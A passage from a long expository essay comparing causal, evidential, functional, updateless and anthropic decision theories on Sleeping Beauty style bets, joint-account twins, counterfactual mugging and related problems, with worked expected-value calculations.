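CDT turns down the bet that EDT accepts in the white room. White takes Black's choice as fixed, because nothing that she does can affect it, though she may be unsure what it is. If she thinks that Black, when awake, accepts with probability q, she values her two options in the $1 and $3 bet like this:

Accepting: 2/3 × (1 + q) × $1 − 1/3 × $3 = −$0.33 + $0.67q

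Declining: 2/3 × q × $1 = $0.67q

Declining is better by 33 cents for every q. Black's bet contributes the same amount to both lines, and White's own bet has an expected value of 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3 = −$0.33. Black reasons the same way, so neither agent bets on Monday. That was the best of their four plans on Sunday.

White still thinks Black's bet is a good one. Each hopes the other will accept, but neither can place the other's bet. Conitzer says that the CDT agent avoids the biased selection of cases because she ignores black-room bets when she is in a white room. At his stakes of 9 and 24, she values her own bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. She accepts his Sunday bet, which is good on either theory, so the shared account has an expected profit of 1, whereas the EDT agents lose 2 for certain.

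CDT is sometimes less cautious than EDT. If the bet wins $3 for an agent who is alone and loses $1 for each agent when there are two, White's own bet is worth 1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $1 = +$0.33, so she accepts a profitable bet that the EDT agents refuse.

### Additive bets

CDT and the ex ante calculation agree in these cases because each counts the deciders once. With P, K and x as before (the prior probability of a state, the number of deciders in it and the result of a single bet), a CDT agent's value for accepting is

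CDT value = Σ P(w) × K(w) × x(w) / Σ P(w) × K(w)

The numerator is the policy's ex ante value and the denominator is the average number of deciders. So the ex ante value equals the CDT value times that average, and the two always have the same sign. For White and Black, the ex ante value is 1.5 × (−$0.33) = −$0.50.

| Problem | Average number of deciders | CDT value | Ex ante value | EDT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
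| White and Black, $1 and $3 | 1.5 | −$0.33 | −$0.50 | +$0.33 |
| White and Black, stakes reversed | 1.5 | +$0.33 | +$0.50 | −$0.33 |
| Two agents with a sensor each | 1 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 | +$0.39 |
| Two mathematicians | 1 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | +$0.25 |
| N copies with calculators | N/2 | −$9.01 | about −$4.5N | about +$0.88N |

Conitzer proves a more general result for a single Beauty who may wake any number of times, with information and options that may vary between awakenings. He calls such a game additive if it meets two conditions. Her actions must not change how often she wakes later or what she knows when she does, and replacing one action with another at a given awakening must change the total payout by the same amount whatever she does at the others. In any additive game, a thirder who follows CDT maximizes her ex ante expected payout.

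The proof splits the ex ante payout into one part for each piece of information Beauty might have on waking. Within each part, every awakening is weighted in proportion to the prior probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder's credence in each awakening, given that information, is proportional to the same probability. So when she picks the act that looks best given her information, she also maximizes that part of the ex ante payout, and her choice does not affect the other parts.

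A halfer who follows CDT has no such guarantee. In Conitzer's counterexample, Beauty wakes once on Heads and twice on Tails, and each time chooses Left, which pays 3 on Heads, or Right, which pays 2 on Tails. The halfer compares 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 with 1/2 × 2 = 1 and goes Left. Always going Right would have earned 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2 on average, against 1.5 for Left. She divides her credence in Tails between two awakenings and then, as a CDT agent, counts the winnings from only one of them. The thirder compares 1 with 1.33 and goes Right. (White's probabilities are the same under either rule, so she declines as an ordinary halfer too.)

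It follows that a causal thirder can't be Dutch booked when the bets form an additive game. They do if Beauty knows the bets in advance, her betting affects neither her awakenings nor the other bets, and she gets the same offer whenever she has the same information. On average, a causal thirder does at least as well in such a game as if she had refused every bet and lost nothing, so she can't be certain to lose.

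The causal halfer accepts the bets in Hitchcock's Dutch book, and her choice at one awakening doesn't depend on what she expects to do at the other. Suppose his waking bet is improved slightly, so that it gains 10 + e on Heads and loses 10 − e each time on Tails. Let q be Beauty's probability that she accepts at the other awakening if there is one. Accepting is then worth e − q(5 − e/2) and declining is worth −q(5 − e/2), so accepting is better by exactly e, whatever q is. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, which restates this calculation from Briggs, points out that both values can be negative and describes the game as close to a deception. But Beauty knows all the terms. The negative part comes from a bet she expects to take on another day, and according to CDT, declining now would not cancel that bet.

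### One bet that needs everyone's consent

CDT loses its protection once the agents share a single bet. In one version, the account wins $2 if both agents are awake and loses $3 if only one is, provided that everyone awake accepts. White's acceptance now adds the whole $2 if Black accepts and nothing if Black declines, instead of a dollar regardless of what Black does.

CDT value of accepting = 2/3 × q × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = (4q − 3)/3 dollars

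She accepts if q is above 3/4. If both agents expect the other to accept, both accept, which is the same losing policy the EDT agents follow. White can't improve on it alone. If she declined, the bet would go ahead only when Black woke by herself, and the ex ante value would fall from −50 cents to 1/4 × (−$3) = −75 cents. If both expect the other to decline, both decline, and that arrangement is also stable.

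The green-room problem has the same pair of stable outcomes. In the version with marbles, suppose everyone plans to say "yes" on drawing green, a plan worth −$20 before the draw. If Alice alone changes her plan to "no", and the experimenter does nothing when people disagree, payments happen only when Alice draws red.

Ex ante value = 0.05 × $12 − 0.45 × $52 = −$22.80

Her "no" makes things worse by $2.80 because it usually blocks the gain. She draws green nine times as often from the mostly green bucket as from the other. So a CDT agent who has drawn green and is sure that the others will say yes says yes too, for the same expected gain of $5.60 that led the EDT agent to say yes.

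"Everyone says no" is also stable. At least two people always hold green marbles, so somebody else will refuse, and Alice's answer changes nothing. The outcome remains stable if the others occasionally say yes by mistake. Suppose each of the others who drew green says yes independently with probability p. Alice's "yes" then takes effect with probability p¹⁷ if the bucket was mostly green and p if it was mostly red. Saying yes is worth 10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p dollars to her, which is positive only if p is above about 95.5%, so a CDT agent must be very confident that the others will follow the bad policy of saying yes before she does so too.

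She needs less confidence that the others will say "yea" in the charity puzzle, where the whole donation is lost if the deciders disagree. If she assigns probability q to the others all saying "yea" and otherwise expects them all to say "nay", she values "yea" at 10 + 900q dollars and "nay" at 700 − 630q. She says "yea" once q exceeds 45%. CDT's recommendation depends on what each agent expects the others to say, so two groups of perfectly competent CDT agents may end up $150 apart.

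### Failures to coordinate

The twins who earn 10 if both go left and 4 if both go right face the difficulty in its simplest form, without private evidence. Going left instead of right adds 10 if the other twin goes left and subtracts 4 if she goes right, so the game is not additive. EDT picks left, while CDT picks right if the probability that the other twin goes left is below 2/7. At exactly 2/7 a CDT agent is indifferent, so there is a third stable arrangement, in which each twin goes left with probability 2/7 and they earn only 2.86 on average.

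Here a CDT agent can reach the better outcome by being optimistic, but Conitzer describes a game in which optimism about the others makes things worse. The philosopher James Shaw designed a game in which a causal thirder earns $200 when she could have averaged $250, and he counted this against thirding. Conitzer replies with Three Awakenings, a game with no coin. Beauty wakes three times without memory of the other awakenings and presses Left or Right each time.

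| Times she presses Right | Payout |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose she is convinced that her other two choices match each other. Pressing Right now then raises the payout by $100, from $200 to $300 if both are Left and from $0 to $100 if both are Right. So a CDT agent presses Right whatever she believes about the other two. She does this all three times and gets $100. An EDT agent compares $200 for three Lefts with $100 for three Rights and presses Left. Three twins with a joint account, each awake once in her own room, would face the same payoffs.

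Beauty's probabilities can't be blamed for this result, because none of them are in dispute. Conitzer takes it as a warning about judging beliefs by how much money people make by acting on them. In a second version, the game goes ahead as described with probability 99%, and otherwise Beauty gets $100 for each press of Left. With correct beliefs she presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and average $201 despite her false belief.

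The problem in Three Awakenings depends on Beauty being certain that the other two choices match each other. If she has a randomizing device that works independently at each awakening, her best plan is to press Right with probability 0.146, which is worth about $221. If she expects to follow that plan at the other awakenings, Left and Right are each worth about $221 to her now, so CDT gives her no reason to abandon the plan.

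### The best plan is always stable

This is an instance of the theorem that when all members of a group have the same payoffs, the best plan available to the group is always an equilibrium. "Everyone says no" and "both go left" are the best plans in their games, so they are equilibria, but the theorem does not rule out the worse equilibria in the same games.

McLennan's result about strategic voters uses the same theorem, since the best way for a group to vote is at least as good as sincere voting and is also an equilibrium. The reasoning also applies to stronger results about sincere voters, in which the probability of a wrong decision approaches zero as the group grows.

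Applying the theorem to people who forget takes more care. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, mention an older reading that treats a forgetful decision maker as an organization of many agents who have the same interests but act at different times and cannot keep each other informed. In their example, a driver leaves a bar at night and takes a highway with two exits that look alike. The first exit leads somewhere disastrous, worth 0, and the second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he reaches a motel, worth 1. When he comes to an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

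If he must do the same thing at both exits, he should drive on and settle for the motel. If he can randomize, his best plan is to turn off with probability 1/3, which is worth 4/3. Suppose that he has adopted this plan and arrives at an exit. He reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 3/5. Holding his choice at the other exit to the plan, he calculates:

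Turning off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Driving on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he is content to randomize as planned. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes this test if the driver weights each exit in proportion to how often he finds himself there, as a thirder does. If he instead splits the probability of each complete journey among the exits on it, as a halfer does, he thinks he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. Turning off is then worth 1.33 and driving on 1.67, so he abandons the best plan.

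He also abandons his original plan if he varies both choices together. With a credence of 3/5 in the first exit, he would want to turn off with probability 2/3. The only plan he would not want to revise, once his beliefs have adjusted to it, is to turn off with probability 5/9, which is worth 1.19. An EDT agent also treats one choice as representing all the others, and like the driver she can come to reject a plan that was best at the start. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning attractive but think neither is valid in every case.

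Inferior plans can also pass their test. In another of their examples, a man chooses left or right, forgets which he chose, and then chooses again. Going right both times is best, but if he expects to go left the second time, he has no reason to go right the first time.

### Agents who are not exact copies

The forgetful driver is one person, so his choices at the two exits follow a single plan. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still support the best plan when agents are less alike and other people's policies depend on the agent's in a more complicated way. They judge plans from an evidential ex ante standpoint, so the best plan is the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent follows it.

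Their method changes what the agent believes about where she is. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might work by simulating her. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, then taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the million to be there. CDT then favours one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A harder example has twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma where each cares only about herself. Theodora wakes twice without remembering, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Cooperating costs Dorothea 2, and Theodora's cooperation brings her 3. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will do so on each waking with probability F(p), where

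F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Ex ante value for Dorothea = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

Exactly this F would result if Theodora, on each waking, simulated Dorothea's choice three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it otherwise. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Her best plan is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth 2.19, and given these beliefs, CDT allows her to follow it.

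Under the same beliefs, CDT also permits two other plans. One is always to defect, which has an ex ante value of 2.08. The other is to cooperate with probability p = 0.36, which has the lowest value of any plan, 1.68. CDT permits this plan because the graph of value against p is flat at its minimum, just as it is at a maximum. In general, CDT permits a plan if no slight shift of probability toward any act would raise the ex ante value to first order.

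This works even if nobody is running simulations. Cooper and colleagues define a rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, that weights the agent's credence that she is facing another person's decision by how sharply that person's policy responds to small changes in her own. They prove that if every response is smooth enough to have a rate of change, the best plan is always compatible with CDT under their rule.

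The result extends to agents with different evidence. The extension treats each possible observation separately and holds fixed what the agent would do after the others. But the rule may then require the agent to doubt what she sees. Cooper and colleagues mention selfish twins with differently coloured shoes. If each twin looks at her feet and concludes that she cannot be the other, CDT can miss the best plan. White and Black do not need to doubt what they see, because ordinary CDT already leads them to decline.

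The extension fails in two kinds of case. It assumes that each choice is randomized independently once everyone's policies are settled, and Cooper and colleagues show that they cannot drop this assumption. For example, in Conitzer's version of Three Awakenings, if Beauty's choices always match, she does best by pressing Left every time, but a CDT agent who expects the other two presses to be Left will press Right.

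It also fails when another agent's response jumps as the agent's policy changes. In an invented example, a predictor pays the agent $10 if her policy is to go left with a probability of exactly 1/2, and nothing otherwise, while she gets an extra dollar whenever she goes left. Randomizing evenly is best, but a CDT agent who expects to do so would rather go left and collect the dollar. Giving her some credence that she is inside the predictor's model, and that going right there makes the $10 more likely, could cancel the temptation. But the same credence would mislead her if going right earned the dollar instead, and where she thinks she is should not depend on which act earns it. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problem with a jump, no theory of self-locating belief works if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treats the agent's act there as making the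 copy's act more likely, and gives no credence to situations that cannot arise.

### Schwarz's two boxes

When agents keep their own winnings, CDT can do worse than EDT even if the bets are additive. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz 2008) describes a case in which you and a stranger each get a box. A coin toss determines whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. If you open yours and find money, you keep it. If you find it empty, you pay $40, plus another $40 if the stranger opens hers. The same rules apply to her, and you don't care what happens to her.

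| Your expected payoff | She opens | She doesn't open |
|---|---|---|
| You open | −$10 | +$10 |
| You don't open | −$20 | $0 |

Opening is better by $10 in both columns, so CDT recommends it. If the stranger is your clone, EDT recommends leaving the box shut, since $0 is better than −$10. Schwarz then adds a bet, offered beforehand, that costs $65 and pays $140 if the boxes are empty. The bet is good, so everybody takes it. Two CDT clones then lose $5 each however the coin falls, while two EDT clones gain $5 each on average.

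Schwarz denies that this counts against CDT. The CDT player did badly because her partner also followed CDT, which no choice of hers could have changed. She would have gained $15 on average with an EDT partner. Given the partner she had, leaving her box shut would have meant an expected loss of $15 instead of a certain loss of $5. He concludes that the game is effectively a Newcomb problem in which the EDT players start with a better partner instead of a fuller box. A Dutch book should expose an inconsistency in how someone values things, and he finds none here.

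The argument is sound if and only if the causal answer to Newcomb's problem is correct, but the case is not a problem for CDT agents who share their money. When both players' winnings go into one account, opening a box adds $60 if it is full and costs $80 if it is empty, because each player pays $40. The average is −$10, so CDT recommends leaving both boxes shut.

In reply to a reader, Schwarz describes a prisoner's dilemma that persists even when the prisoners share a goal. You face the usual choice, and the other prisoner will get whatever sentence you get, but he falsely believes that his position is just like yours. Defecting shortens both sentences whatever he does, so you defect even if you care only about their total. He reasons the same way, so you both defect and do worse than if you had both cooperated. This does not contradict the theorem about common payoffs, which assumes that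 everyone understands the game. If the other prisoner knew how the sentences worked, he would cooperate while you defected, which is the best plan for you both.

Schwarz's main purpose was to defend causal halfers. Suppose Beauty can pay $40 at each awakening for a bet that returns $100 on Heads. A halfer's table for this bet is the same as the one for the boxes, with her other awakening in place of the stranger. She accepts and loses $10 on average, and Schwarz excuses her on the same grounds. The excuse is weaker here, because both box players were right to give the coin an even chance and lost through a conflict of interest, whereas Beauty has no such conflict with herself. She would also avoid the loss while still following CDT if she were a thirder, since she would value the bet at 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $40 = −$6.67 and refuse it.

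## What functional decision theory recommends

An FDT agent declines White's bet whether the agents bet separately or share a single bet. Unlike an EDT agent, she chooses as if her choice also sets her twin's. She also does not condition on what she has seen, and only this second difference protects the joint account.

### How the formula treats an observation

Let V be the utility of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and a an act. Yudkowsky and Soares write each theory as an instruction to choose the act with the highest expected value of V, given certain conditions:

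EDT: E(V | observation = x, act = a)

CDT: E(V | observation = x, do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(output on input x = a))

The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, changes whatever depends on that variable, and leaves everything else as it was. A CDT agent applies it to her own physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of her decision procedure, which also changes her twin's act or an accurate prediction of her act.

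EDT and CDT condition on the agent's observation, which removes every possibility in which she sees something else. FDT keeps those possibilities in the calculation and uses the observation only to identify which output she is setting.

Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing the second one full. The agent sees that the second box is full. If she conditions on this, she values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only the second at $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. An FDT agent still counts the cases in which the second box is empty. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw the second one empty.

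Taking one box when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Taking both when it is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

She takes one box. A displayed formula in that passage includes the condition that the box is full, but this must be a mistake, because the formula can't give these numbers with that condition.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write FDT as a sum over states s of the world:

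FDT value of a = Σ P(s | do(output = a)) × u(s, a)

The agent's observations are again among the inputs to the procedure. One of their examples is a letter from an honest and accurate predictor to a homeowner who may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the owner will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who has received the letter pays, because paying would then mean that she has no termites. To find FDT's answer, *Cheating Death in Damascus* sums over four states, two of which contain no letter, although the agent is holding one. Paying leaves the probability of termites where it was, so she refuses. (The calculation also charges her $1,000 when no letter comes, which overstates the cost of being someone who pays but does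 not affect the verdict.)

So neither paper has the agent condition on her observation. But the formulas above set only one output, for the input she has received. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that sets a whole policy, meaning the outputs for all inputs together. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents, like the joint account.

### White's bet with and without updating

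In the policy version, White compares the four plans for the $1 and $3 bet using prior probabilities. Accepting in both rooms is worth −$0.50, and the best plan is to never accept, so she declines.

The version that sets a single output needs more care because two copies of a procedure are certain to agree only if they receive the same input, and White sees a white room while Black sees a black one. Similarly, 6288 + 1048 has the same answer everywhere, but that doesn't determine the answer to 6288 + 1049. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT still lacks a full theory of when distinct procedures are similar enough to vary together.

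Suppose that White sets only the output for the white room and thinks that Black, when awake, accepts with probability q. Using the prior probabilities, she calculates that accepting changes the value of the plan by ½ × $1 − ¼ × $3 = −$0.25 whatever q is, so she still declines. If the two agents share one bet, which goes ahead only if everyone awake accepts, the change is ½ × q × $2 − ¼ × $3 = q − 0.75 dollars. She accepts if q is above 3/4, as a CDT agent would. The policy version avoids this coordination problem because it sets the outputs for both rooms together.

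Suppose that White treats the two outputs as one but updates before she chooses. With a probability of 2/3 for "both awake", she values the shared output "accept" at +$0.33. The EDT agent makes the same calculation with the same numbers, even though White now thinks of herself as setting Black's choice instead of merely having evidence about it.

Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed before FDT, goes wrong in the green-room problem because an agent who follows it updates on what she has seen. She chooses as if setting the output of a computation that others also run, but by then she is 90% confident of heads. She therefore values a shared "yes" at +$5.60, though the policy of saying yes loses $20 on average.

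In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which the agent doesn't update her probabilities on what she observes. A policy assigns an act to each situation in which she might have to act, and she follows the policy with the highest expected value, calculated from the prior probabilities of the possible worlds. Under that policy, she says no when she sees a green room.

In a conference version of the same paper, Soares and Levinstein (2017) call FDT a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to timeless decision theory. They refer readers to Dai for details of the version they favour. The name "functional" draws attention to the shared output, which was already part of timeless decision theory, but the part of FDT that saves the money here came from Dai.

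### Evidential decision theory without updating

If that is right, an EDT agent who doesn't update should also decline the bet. Paul Christiano proposed such a theory in response to his calculator case. The agent still treats her choice as evidence about others' choices, but she calculates the expected utility of accepting from prior probabilities, by asking what to expect if an agent with her nature and observations accepts. White therefore counts every state in which she or her twin would be offered the bet, gets the ex ante value of −$0.50, and declines.

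The table gives the advantage of accepting over declining for each way of connecting the two choices. As before, q is the probability that Black accepts when awake. It affects the advantage only for an agent who varies her own act alone.

| What White varies | Separate bets, after updating | Separate bets, by the prior | Shared bet, after updating | Shared bet, by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
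| Both acts, as evidence | +$0.33 | −$0.50 | +$0.33 | −$0.50 |
| Both acts, as outputs of one procedure | +$0.33 | −$0.50 | +$0.33 | −$0.50 |
| Her own act only, as a cause | −$0.33 | −$0.25 | −$1 + $1.33q | −$0.75 + $q |

The top two rows are identical, so once White regards the choices as linked, the result depends on whether she updates and not on the kind of link. A CDT agent does not link the choices at all, so she can update safely when the bets are separate. With a shared bet, she may choose wrongly in either column if she is confident enough that Black will accept.

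Christiano argues for giving up updating on the grounds that the usual arguments for updating are about betting. Some rely on counting the observers who would see the same evidence, and others on the fact that someone who bets at other odds can be Dutch booked. He thinks these arguments constrain what an agent should do, which is the result of an expected utility calculation, not the probabilities that go into it. In the calculator case, an agent who keeps her prior of 1/2 still bets exactly as someone who is 99% confident should, because the 99 to 1 ratio of deciders enters her expected utility calculation once.

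He also allows a limited form of updating, in which the agent drops any world where her decision has no effect. This never changes her choice, since such a world adds the same amount to the value of every option. Under this rule, White makes a mistake when she wakes and drops the state in which only Black is awake. If her choice is linked to Black's, her decision does have an effect in that state, because accepting costs the account $3.

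A case that Isaacs and Levinstein devised as an objection to EDT gives the same result. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. A light then flashes twice, with his memory erased in between. Each flash is red with probability 90% on tails and 10% on heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too. He is sure that he will always make the same choice on seeing red. (They mention a variant with twins, which needs no memory loss.)

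Paying can't affect the coin, but it makes red a less reliable sign of tails. If John reasons as a thirder, seeing red leaves him 90% confident of torture if he does not pay and about 87% confident if he does. EDT therefore recommends paying if he minds torture enough. Isaacs and Levinstein blame EDT for using the probability of the coin's result given the act, whereas CDT and FDT use a probability that the act does not change. Yet if John follows EDT without updating, he also refuses to pay. Tails has a prior probability of 1/2 whether or not he is someone who pays on red, and being such a person costs him $1.09 on average.

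Updateless EDT and FDT still differ. In the medical case where one gene causes both smoking and cancer, the agent observes nothing, so giving up updating doesn't change EDT's recommendation. It is still to abstain, while FDT recommends smoking.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong reaches updateless verdicts by asking what agents can truly believe about each other. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents might reach. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they make decisions that make it true. If White and Black believe that they will decide alike, they do, because each solves the mirror image of the other's problem. If they believe that they will decide differently, they still reason in the same way and reach the same decision, so the belief is false. Armstrong notes that even CDT can be seen as accepting a self-confirming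 linking, roughly that the other agent will maximize utility as if the two decisions were independent.

Under his anthropic decision theory ("anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own existence and position), an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to the possible worlds. An outsider gives "both awake" a probability of 1/2, so White values accepting at −$0.50 and declines.

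The agents need not be identical. Suppose that two agents devoted to the same cause can each buy a coupon that pays £1 on Tails, and that each has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon's colour at another 5 pence. They can safely believe that they will decide alike if the price is below 67 pence or above 72 pence. Between those prices, an agent who liked the colour might buy while the other refused, so the belief would not be self-confirming. Armstrong therefore has them treat their decisions as linked only outside that range.

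The price at which an agent stops buying depends on what she values as well as on how the agents are linked. If the colour makes no difference, an agent who values only her own winnings, and places no value on worlds in which she does not exist, expects half the gain of one who values total winnings, so both stop buying at 67 pence. An agent who values average winnings stops at 50 pence.

White's bet has the same pattern. If it wins $1 when both agents are awake and loses L dollars when only one is, an anthropic decision theorist accepts if L is below 2, whether she cares about the joint account or only her own money. If she cares about the average winnings of those awake, she accepts only if L is below 1. With a loss of $1.50, for example, she would accept in the first two cases but not the third.

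An average also depends on who is included. Armstrong shows that if the Beauties include bystanders who never buy coupons in the average, the most they will pay for a coupon rises from 50 pence towards 67. By his formula, it is 57 pence with one bystander and 65 with ten. He compares this with the halfer's difficulty over which observers to count, and suggests that the apparent dispute about probability may be about whose welfare matters.

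Armstrong recommends his theory for the gains it makes possible and does not claim that it is the ideal theory of rational choice. Agents in different positions would need to agree on how to divide those gains. White and Black have a joint account, so they don't need to.

### The marble problem as a counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's problem of counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Suppose the coin lands tails. You now know that paying will cost you $100 and bring you nothing, so an agent who updates on the result refuses. An updateless agent pays because it still follows the policy that was best before the toss.

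Benya Fallenstein argued that the marble problem has the same form, using an example with more extreme numbers. A million people with the same goal sit in separate rooms, and a coin lands heads with probability 1/1000. On heads, the experimenter asks all of them to answer H or T, and on tails, he asks one person chosen at random. The world survives if everyone answers H on heads, or if the chosen person answers T on tails.

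The world survives with probability 99.9% if everyone's policy is to answer T, and 0.1% if everyone's policy is to answer H. But being asked is strong evidence of heads, because on tails each person has only one chance in a million of being asked. The odds are 999 to 1 against heads before someone is asked, and about 1,000 to 1 in favour afterwards. If she updates on this and expects everyone to answer as she does, she answers H.

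In the original mugging, you pay for the sake of a possibility that your evidence has ruled out. Here, a person answers T for the sake of possibilities that her evidence has made very improbable, since it has ruled out every case in which the coin landed tails and the experimenter asked somebody else. Fallenstein defends this by treating a person's reasoning as a computation whose result matters even where she is not the one asked. If the coin landed tails and the experimenter asked someone else, that person would reason the same way and reach the same answer, so she cannot ignore that case.

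White's refusal fits this description. In the states where she is awake, accepting contributes ½ × $2 − ¼ × $3 = +$0.25 to the ex ante value. The state in which only Black is awake contributes −$0.75, which makes the total negative. White knows that this state did not occur, but an updateless White still gives up a favourable bet because of it.

The comparison holds only for agents who treat their choices as linked. A CDT agent updates and would never pay in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, yet she can turn down both bets. She declines White's separate bet because she expects her own part of it to lose, and she can refuse the marble bet if she expects the others to refuse.

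One reader objected that an agent might not care what happens in worlds other than her own. Then even an updateless agent would refuse to pay the mugger. Likewise, if White cares about the account only in states where she is awake, the −$0.75 drops out of her sum and she accepts. Fallenstein replied that a decision theory takes an agent's values as given, and also doubted that these values were a natural way to defend updating. When the agent's existence depends on a decision, she needs some utility for not existing, and updating does not determine what that utility should be. The reply is stronger for White and Black than for selfish agents, because each is supposed to want the account to grow whether or not she is awake.

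### Acting against what one knows

The most common objection to updateless choice is that an agent with evidence should act on it. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek says that someone who can see the sums in both transparent boxes should take both, since otherwise she gives up money. He mentions that Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, whose *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, have constructed variants in which FDT's advice is harder to accept.

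In a hard case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she has a 0.09% chance of mistaking someone who refuses for someone who pays. An agent who always pays loses $1,000, while one who always refuses loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after the agent has received the demand and knows that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

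Yudkowsky and Soares answer that FDT agents respond to evidence, because they may set different outputs for different observations. For the agent with the bag of balls, the best policy by prior probabilities is to accept after a red ball and decline after a blue one, which is also what she would do if she updated. An updateless agent uses her evidence to choose among the entries in her policy, but she still counts what the policy would do in cases that her evidence excludes.

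They also argue that both EDT and CDT agents would bind themselves in advance to take only one transparent box, and that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. They say a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for receiving information. Both arguments rest on the fact that FDT agents usually find a full box, while EDT and CDT agents usually find an empty one.

Schwarz argues that faring better doesn't show that an agent chose better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he accepts that nearly everyone who takes one transparent box leaves with $1 million, while most who take both leave with $1,000. He still considers taking both the rational choice, because it guarantees anyone facing the boxes $1,000 more than taking one. On his account, the one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them better options.

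That explanation is less convincing for White and Black, because nobody has examined their dispositions and rewarded a particular one. The account falls by 50 cents a run because of their bets. An opponent of FDT can still object that White, once awake, can rule out that only Black is awake. This objection is less decisive than it looks, because the states described without names are "one awake" and "both awake", and somebody wakes in each. White's evidence rules out neither state, just as a green marble rules out neither bucket. The updateless agent holds that the group should not update on something that one of its members was bound to observe.

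It is harder to say how much an agent should decline to update on. FDT's formula takes both a set of probabilities and an observation, so someone has to decide which facts the probabilities already include. For White, the obvious starting point is Sunday. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a related theory, Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, that goes back much further. It tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone had made predictions about her. This answer is definite, but it relies on probabilities that no adult remembers having.

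Choosing a prior is even more awkward when the evidence comes from pure reasoning. The two mathematicians with a joint account avoid their losing bet only if the one who has a proof evaluates the bet using the probabilities she had before she found the proof. She must therefore give weight to the possibility that her theorem is false. An updateless agent can do this mechanically, but a perfect reasoner would never have been uncertain about the theorem, so there may be no ideal prior for her to return to.

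FDT needs impossible suppositions for another reason. If an agent's procedure is a fixed mathematical function that outputs "decline", then it is mathematically impossible for that function to output "accept", but she still has to imagine what would follow if it did. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks critics have exaggerated this problem. Most people don't know exactly which function describes their reasoning, so for them "if my procedure output 'accept'" can mean "if I had a different procedure", which is possible. The problem arises only for agents who are certain which function they run, such as a program that can read its own code, and he argues that existing theories of impossible suppositions could handle even these cases.

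He leaves open how an agent should choose among the many ways of filling in such a supposition. White needs an answer if she sets one output at a time, because she has to know whether Black would also accept if her own procedure's output in a white room were to accept. If she chooses a policy for both rooms, she doesn't have to infer one output from the other.

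## Repairs that change the agents' beliefs or their share of the credit

An EDT agent who gives up updating declines White's bet, but a defender of EDT may want an agent who updates to decline it too. When she updates, the number of deciders affects her calculation twice, through her probabilities and through the payoff she expects. She could try to remove the effect on her probabilities by halving. A less familiar proposal leaves her probabilities alone and divides the payoff among the people who bring it about.

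### Halving with EDT, thirding with CDT

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argued that EDT agents should be halfers and CDT agents should be thirders. The argument appeared again in 2010 as the chapter "Putting a Value on Beauty". Suppose that Beauty, who wakes once on Heads and twice on Tails, can take a bet at every awakening that wins $1 on Tails and loses $3 on Heads. Before the experiment, the expected value of always accepting is 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50.

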